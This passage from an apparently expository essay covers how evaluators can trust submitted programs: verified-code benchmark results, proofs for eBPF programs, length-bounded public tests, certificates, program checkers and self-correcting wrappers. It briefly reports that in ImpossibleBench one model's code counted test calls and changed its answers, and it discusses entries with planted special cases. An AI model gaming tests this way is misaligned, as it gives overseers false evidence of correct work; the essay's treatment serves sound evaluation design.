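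| Benchmark | Starting point | Language | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, with *AxDafny* | Program and specification | Dafny | 782 | 92.7% |
| Vericoding | Specification | Dafny | 2,334 after checks | 82% |
| Vericoding | Specification | Verus (Rust) | 2,166 after checks | 44% |
| Vericoding | Specification | Lean | 6,368 after checks | 27% |
| Part of VeriContest, with VCG | Problem description | Rust | 687 | 7.8% |

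The vericoding tasks differ between languages, so those three rates are not directly comparable. But *AlgoVeri* (2026), which gave models matching tasks in all three languages, also found that the models did better in Dafny. In Verus they struggled to satisfy both Rust's syntax and the verifier's rules, and in Lean they often cited theorems that do not exist.

VCG has to write the specification as well as the program and the proof, which probably explains part of its low rate. Published rates on the same problems were even lower, at 5.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1.9 percent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7, though the systems had different budgets. A contest whose owner supplies the specification is closer to the vericoding experiments.

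Two earlier Lean benchmarks, CLEVER with 161 tasks and VERINA with 189, also include writing the specification. *WybeCoder* (2026) used tasks from both to measure how success grows with more attempts. The share of problems with a program that passes the tests rose quickly to nearly 100 percent, while the share with a proof rose much more slowly. An evaluator that required proofs would therefore reject many programs that pass every test, some of which are probably correct.

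Weak specifications may inflate the vericoding success rates. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate specifications between languages and had a model compare each translation with the original, to catch errors such as a postcondition replaced by "true". When they inspected a random sample by hand, they still found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost conditions in translation, and others were already incomplete in the human-written original. For some Lean tasks, they also ran the finished program on tests that the model had not seen.

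Most of these tasks ask for a single function, so the success rates say little about systems the size of seL4.

### Programs that the eBPF verifier rejects

Proofs can also allow the kernel to accept safe programs that a static analyser, such as Linux's eBPF verifier, would otherwise reject. Sun's *bpf*, a set of kernel changes proposed in November 2025, would let users supply the missing proof. When the verifier gets stuck, it writes out the exact condition that would let it continue. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof of that condition, and the kernel checks the proof before the verifier continues.

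In one example, a program shifts a 32-bit number right by 31 places, which leaves either 0 or −1. It then takes the bitwise AND of the result and −134, which gives either 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the value is −136, so it never runs. The verifier's descriptions of possible values are too loose to rule out −136, so it treated the branch as reachable and rejected the program because the branch reads an uninitialized register. The solver's proof that the branch is unreachable has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

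Sun reports that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs (79 percent) passed with such proofs. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest ones in under about three seconds. The kernel has to rely on a checker of about 5,000 lines, while the solvers that find the proofs have more than 500,000.

The 79 percent may not hold for the programs developers usually write. Sun compiled the same source code with different compiler settings, which gave 1,588 files, and kept 512 that the verifier analyzed in different ways. A kernel maintainer who looked at the failures found that many were similar.

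The kernel still does most of the analysis in this design. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, instead has programmers annotate their code, and a small checker verifies the proof for the compiled program. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype closer to Necula and Lee's original scheme. A tool outside the kernel finds the loop invariants and puts them in a certificate. The kernel's checker confirms that each invariant holds on entry, still holds after each iteration and is strong enough to justify every memory access. So far the prototype handles only a subset of eBPF programs. The safety policy is a harder problem, because it has to cover every kernel function that a program may call and be updated as those functions change.

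## Length limits, fresh tests and checks on each answer

An evaluator that accepts programs without proofs can learn about them from their source code and from the outputs of test runs. Hoyrup and Rojas showed that, for a wide range of questions and with unlimited computing time, the code adds nothing to the test runs beyond an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for the same function. The size of the submitted file is such a bound. If the file has 1,000 bytes, the shortest program for its function has at most 1,000 bytes.

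### What a length bound adds to test runs

Hoyrup gives a short proof for formats in which every program halts. Suppose one judge, the reader, can confirm some semantic property from source code. Another judge, the tester, can't see the code but can run the submission on any input and knows it is at most k bits long. The tester lists every program in the format that is at most k bits long, runs them all on more and more inputs, and crosses off each one whose output differs from the submission's. Meanwhile, the reader examines every program on the list. Once the reader has confirmed all the programs that remain, the tester confirms the submission.

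This verdict is right because the reader must have confirmed the submission, which is on the list and which the tester never crosses off. The tester also confirms every submission that has the property, because it eventually crosses off each listed program that computes a different function from the submission, and the reader eventually confirms each one that computes the same function.

If programs may hang, the tester could wait forever for the output it needs to rule one out. Hoyrup and Rojas avoid this problem with Kleene's theorem. Their result also covers judges that may change their verdict up to a fixed number of times.

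The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem implies that the length bound doesn't help a judge that must always reach a verdict on total programs. But in 1958 Richard Friedberg found a property that a judge can confirm only with such a bound. In Hoyrup and Rojas's version, each program outputs 0 or 1 for every whole number. A program has the property if it always outputs 0, or if its first 1 comes at a position n with a short description, meaning that some program of fewer than log₂(n) − 1 bits outputs n zeros followed by a 1.

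Suppose a submission has 30 bits. The judge runs it on the first 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion. If the submission outputs a 1, the judge searches for a short program that produces the same zeros followed by the 1, and confirms the property if it finds such a program. If all the outputs are 0, the judge confirms the property immediately. The submission might still output its first 1 later, but then log₂(n) − 1 is at least 31, so the 30-bit submission is itself a short enough description.

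Without the length bound, no number of zeros would be enough, because the first 1 could always come later, at a position without a short description. There are infinitely many such positions because short programs are scarce. Even with the bound, this method takes 2^8002 test runs for a 1,000-byte program, so Friedberg's example matters only in principle.

Hoyrup and Rojas also found cases where the code adds more than a length bound. One involves judges with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can. A judge with an oracle for the halting problem can learn from a program's code that it will never answer. If the judge can only run the program and knows a bound on the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour, no oracle is enough to establish this. The only behaviours that count here are answering at some point and never answering, and both have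 very short programs, so the bound doesn't limit how long the submission might take to answer. For total programs, the code again adds only the bound, provided the oracle can at least solve the halting problem.

The code can also give the judge more information than test runs and a length bound when the judge has to produce a complicated infinite object instead of a verdict. Hoyrup and Rojas proved this for programs that may hang and left the question open for total programs. Test runs and a length bound are also not enough, in general, to reconstruct a program that computes the same function.

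### Public tests for short programs

A length limit becomes practical if the owner accepts a small share of wrong answers and a small risk of being misled. Suppose the prime contest limits entries to 1,000 bytes, which is plenty for the Miller-Rabin test with its seven bases. The judge draws m random numbers and publishes them with the correct answers before anyone writes an entry.

By the formula for a single fixed program, an entry that is wrong on more than a share e of the range passes with probability below (1 − e)^m. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, since there are two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So the chance that any program of at most k bits with an error above e passes all m tests is below

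> 2^(k+1) × (1 − e)^m

This is the *Occam bound*, named after the medieval philosopher associated with a preference for simple explanations. It goes back to *Occam's razor* (Blumer and others, 1987), which showed that a method for finding nearly the shortest rule that fits the observations can also learn to predict.

For 1,000 bytes, k is 8,000. Suppose the judge wants to exclude error rates above 1 percent, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Since (1 − e)^m is at most exp(−em), it is enough for em to reach 8,001 × ln 2 + ln 1,000,000, which is about 5,560. Dividing by e = 0.01 gives m, about 556,000 tests.

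In all but one in a million draws of the tests, every program within the length limit that passes is correct on at least 99 percent of the range. Submitters can therefore study all the tests, try again as often as they like, or generate millions of candidates and keep whatever passes, without weakening this guarantee.

A lookup entry no longer fits within the length limit. The 556,000 numbers and their answers take up about 4.5 megabytes. The answers alone compress well because most of them are "composite", but they would still take about 11,000 bytes after ideal compression. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter on learning theory, notes that nobody would expect a table of stored examples to predict anything, and that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the permitted length approaches the length of the data.

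The length limit has to count everything the program uses, because an entry that downloads a file can keep its table in that file. A standard library can be left out of the count if its contents were final before the draw, because it doesn't change the number of possible entries.

### Choosing the program before the tests

If the submitter has to hand in the program before the judge draws the tests, the factor 2^(k+1) disappears, because the judge has to rule out a lucky pass by only that one program. Then em needs to reach only ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, which takes about 1,400 tests however long the program is.

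The two cases differ by a factor of 400 because a submitter who sees the tests before handing in a program can search for a bad one that happens to pass them. The judge then needs enough tests to make it unlikely that any such program exists. The submitter can't do this search if the program is handed in before the tests are drawn.

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) points out that the bound works because short programs are few, not because they are simple. It holds for any list of programs fixed before the draw, however long the programs are. The only change is that the number of programs on the list replaces 2^(k+1).

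| Programs the guarantee covers | Tests needed for 1 percent error and a one-in-a-million failure chance |
|---|---|
| One program, handed in before the draw | About 1,400 |
| A million programs, handed in before the draw | About 2,800 |
| All programs of at most 100 bytes | About 57,000 |
| All programs of at most 1,000 bytes | About 556,000 |
| All programs of at most 10,000 bytes | About 5.5 million |

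For most contests, the easiest approach is to draw the tests after submissions close. If submitters can revise their programs after seeing the results, each revision needs a new draw, and the chances of failure add up. A length limit is more useful when the tests have to stay public, or when there are so many versions that new draws would be impractical.

Being short is no evidence that a program is correct. Leaving out the range check makes the nine-base Miller-Rabin program shorter but wrong.

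### Rare inputs, hostile inputs and other distributions

A length limit of 1,000 bytes does not exclude the entry with one planted error. A 64-bit number takes 8 bytes and a comparison takes a few more, so a correct primality test can fit within the limit along with an error on any number the submitter chooses. The tests would have to include every number in the range to expose all such entries.

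More tests reduce the permitted error rate only slowly. Lecture notes from the University of Washington rearrange the bound to give the largest error rate that can remain after a given number of tests. For 1,000-byte programs and a failure chance of one in a million, a billion tests still allow an error rate of 0.00056 percent, or about 100 trillion numbers in the contest's range.

Such rare errors also happen by accident. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) describes a processor that divided numbers using a table with five missing entries. At double precision, it made about one error in every 9 billion random divisions. A million random tests would have had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding an error.

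The Occam bound limits a program's error rate on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the judge's tests. If the judge draws numbers uniformly below 2^64, only about one in 18 million is below a trillion. A program that is wrong on every number below a trillion would have about a 97 percent chance of passing all 556,000 tests, and its error rate would be well under 1 percent. But it would be useless to someone who mostly needs answers for small numbers. The judge can avoid this by drawing tests from the inputs that users actually send, if those are known and don't change.

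Nor does the bound protect against an attacker who chooses the inputs. That takes a guarantee for every input, including the rarest.

### Answers that come with certificates

The owner can check each answer while the program is in use, instead of trying to approve the program once and for all. *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposed building such checks into hardware and software.

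Whole-number division shows how simple a check can be. If a program divides a by b and returns a quotient q and a remainder r, the answer is right exactly when a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b. The check takes one multiplication, one addition and three comparisons, and it catches every wrong answer, including those from special cases.

For other tasks, the program can return a *certificate*, extra information that makes its answer easy to check. In the prime contest, a factor certifies that a number is composite. Factors of very large numbers can be practically impossible to find, but the program can instead return a base for which the number fails the Miller-Rabin test. At least three quarters of all possible bases work for any odd composite number above 9. Base 37 works for the planted number, 3,825,123,056,546,413,051.

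The answer "prime" can have a certificate too. It consists of a number g and the prime factors of n − 1. The evaluator checks that g^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n, and that g^((n−1)/q) does not for any prime factor q of n − 1. For n = 31, the factors of 30 are 2, 3 and 5, and g = 3 works:

| Power of 3 | Remainder on division by 31 |
|---|---|
| 3^30 | 1 |
| 3^15 | 30 |
| 3^10 | 25 |
| 3^6 | 16 |

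These remainders show that the powers of 3 first return to 1 at the 30th power. The powers therefore leave 30 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with 31. These must be all the numbers from 1 to 30, so 31 is prime. For a large n, the prime factors of n − 1 need their own certificates, but the numbers to certify soon become small.

A wrapper that rejects every answer without a valid certificate will block the dishonest entry's answer of "prime" for the planted number, because no valid certificate exists. The owner doesn't need to know that the entry contains a special case. The entry's author can still make it return no answer on chosen inputs, so the owner may want a slow but trusted program as a backup.

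Finding a certificate can be harder than finding the answer. One kind of certificate that a large number n is prime requires factoring n − 1, which can take far longer than running the Baillie-PSW test on n. Other kinds avoid this factoring but are more complicated.

### Checkers that question the program

Some tasks have no known short certificates, but an evaluator can still check an answer by running the program on related inputs. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan called a procedure that does this a *program checker*. Mori and Itoh define it informally in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. If the program is correct, the checker reports "correct" with high probability on any input. If the program's answer is wrong, the checker reports "incorrect" with high probability. If the answer is right but the program is wrong elsewhere, either report is acceptable. Blum and Kannan also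 wanted checkers to run faster than any program for the task, so that a checker couldn't just recompute the answer.

One of their examples concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A program that answers "isomorphic" can give the renaming as a certificate. Nobody knows a short certificate for "not isomorphic" that works for all graphs.

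To check a "not isomorphic" answer, the checker picks G or H with equal probability, renames its points at random and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are different, a correct program answers yes when the checker picked G and no when it picked H. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph gives no information about which one it came from, so the program's answer matches the checker's choice only half the time. The probability that a wrong "not isomorphic" answer passes twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

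An evaluator can check a matrix product quickly without running the program again. Suppose a program claims that C is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B. The evaluator draws a column v of random zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C contains an entry that isn't 0. Changing the matching entry of v changes the result for that row, so at most half of all choices of v hide the error. Repeating the check with twenty random columns misses a wrong product less than once in a million and takes about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying the matrices in the usual way.

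### Correcting a program without finding the error

An evaluator can sometimes recover the right answer from a program that gets a particular input wrong. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises the method, which Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed. One procedure tests whether the program is right on most inputs, and another uses its answers on those inputs to correct the rest. MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* notes that this works only for certain classes of functions.

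The simplest such class is the *linear* functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. An example is f(x) = 37x modulo 100, which is the last two digits of 37x. Suppose a submitted program P computes this function correctly except for a special case that returns 0 when x is 42, instead of the right answer, 54 (37 × 42 = 1,554).

To compute f(42), the wrapper draws a random number r from 0 to 99 and returns P(42 + r) − P(r), with all arithmetic modulo 100:

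| r | 42 + r | P(42 + r) | P(r) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 7 | 59 | 5 | 54 |
| 13 | 55 | 35 | 81 | 54 |
| 90 | 32 | 84 | 30 | 54 |
| 0 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | 84 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The answer is right unless r is 0 or 42, because only those values make the wrapper run P on 42. The wrapper therefore gives a wrong answer only 2 percent of the time on an input where P was always wrong. With 64-bit numbers instead of two-digit ones, the chance falls to 2 in 2^64, or about one in 9 billion billion. For practical purposes, the wrapper removes the special case without anyone having to find it or read the code.

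Suppose P is wrong on a share e of all inputs. r and x + r are each uniformly random on their own, so each run is wrong with probability e, and the difference between the two results is wrong with probability at most 2e. This is true for every x, including one that an attacker picked, because the wrapper draws r after x is chosen. To reduce the risk, the wrapper can repeat the calculation with new values of r and take the most common result. If e is 1 percent, the chance that most of eleven results are wrong is below 3 in 100 million.

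Random tests can therefore provide a guarantee for every input, but the evaluator first has to show that e is small. It can do this without a trusted program for f by drawing random pairs x and y and checking whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). Moshkovitz (2016) notes in *Linearity Testing* that a test needs at least three runs of the program. For functions on strings of bits, any answers to two different nonzero inputs fit some linear function, so two runs can't show that P isn't linear.

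If this check fails for a small share d of all pairs, P differs from some linear function on at most a share 2d of inputs, because each input where they differ fails the check with at least half of all partners. To show that e is at most 1 percent, the evaluator has to rule out values of d above 0.5 percent. The evaluator can do this, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, by testing about 2,800 random pairs and finding no failure, provided the submitter handed in P before the evaluator drew the pairs.

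P might still be close to the wrong linear function, such as 38x. A linear function modulo 100 is determined by its value at 1, so the evaluator computes f(1) with the same correction method and checks that it is 37. The evaluator shouldn't rely on P(1) alone, because the submitter may have planted a special case there.

All of this assumes that P keeps no memory between runs. If P had stored the 7 from its first run, then on receiving 65 it could subtract, work out that the wrapper was computing f(42), and choose its second output to make the difference 0. In ImpossibleBench, one model's code counted how often the tests had called it and changed its answer accordingly. The wrapper therefore has to start each run from the same clean state, and P must not be able to predict r.

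The method is more useful for functions that take a lot of computation. Let p be a prime and g a number whose powers give every remainder from 1 to p − 1 on division by p. The *discrete logarithm* of one of these remainders, h, is the exponent y for which g^y leaves remainder h. Nobody knows a fast way to find y on ordinary computers when p is large, and some ciphers depend on this. If a program finds y for only 1 percent of all h, the wrapper can multiply h by g^r for a random r, run the program on the result and subtract r from its answer. The wrapper can check the answer by raising g to that power, and repeat with a new r until the answer is right, which takes 100 attempts on average.

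Polynomials also let a wrapper correct a program's wrong answers. An earlier example asked for the determinant of a 100 × 100 matrix modulo a large prime and restricted submissions to formulas. With correction, a submission can be any program that is right on most matrices. To find the determinant of a matrix X, the wrapper draws a random matrix R and runs the program on X + R, X + 2R and so on up to X + 101R. The determinant of X + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most 100, so 101 correct values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the answer. Each of the 101 matrices is uniformly random on its own, so if the program is wrong on one matrix in 10,000, an attempt fails at most about 1 percent of the time.

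### Tasks without a known check

Self-correction requires computing the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs. Nobody knows how to do this for primality, since you can't tell whether x is prime from whether r and x + r are. An owner in the prime contest therefore has to rely on certificates.

Certificates often exist for only one of the two possible answers. If a program finds a school timetable that meets every condition, anyone can check it, but if the program answers that no such timetable exists, there may be no short certificate to check. Finding timetables is NP-complete in general, and most specialists doubt that "no" answers to such problems always have short certificates. Nobody knows whether any NP-complete problem has a program checker in Blum and Kannan's sense. The same difficulty affects optimisation. A delivery company can easily measure a proposed route,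 but it usually can't check quickly that no shorter route exists.

Some tasks have no precise rule for what counts as a right answer. For example, a program that summarises documents can return text that reads well but leaves out the most important fact. Detecting the omission would take about as much understanding of the document as writing a good summary. The owner can check features such as length or whether every quoted sentence occurs in the source, but a program can pass those checks and still return a misleading summary.

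Checking answers also doesn't restrict what else a program does. A program that returns the right factors every time could still copy the user's files to another computer, so the owner has to isolate the program to prevent that. A wrapper can limit leaks through timing by releasing every answer after the same fixed delay.
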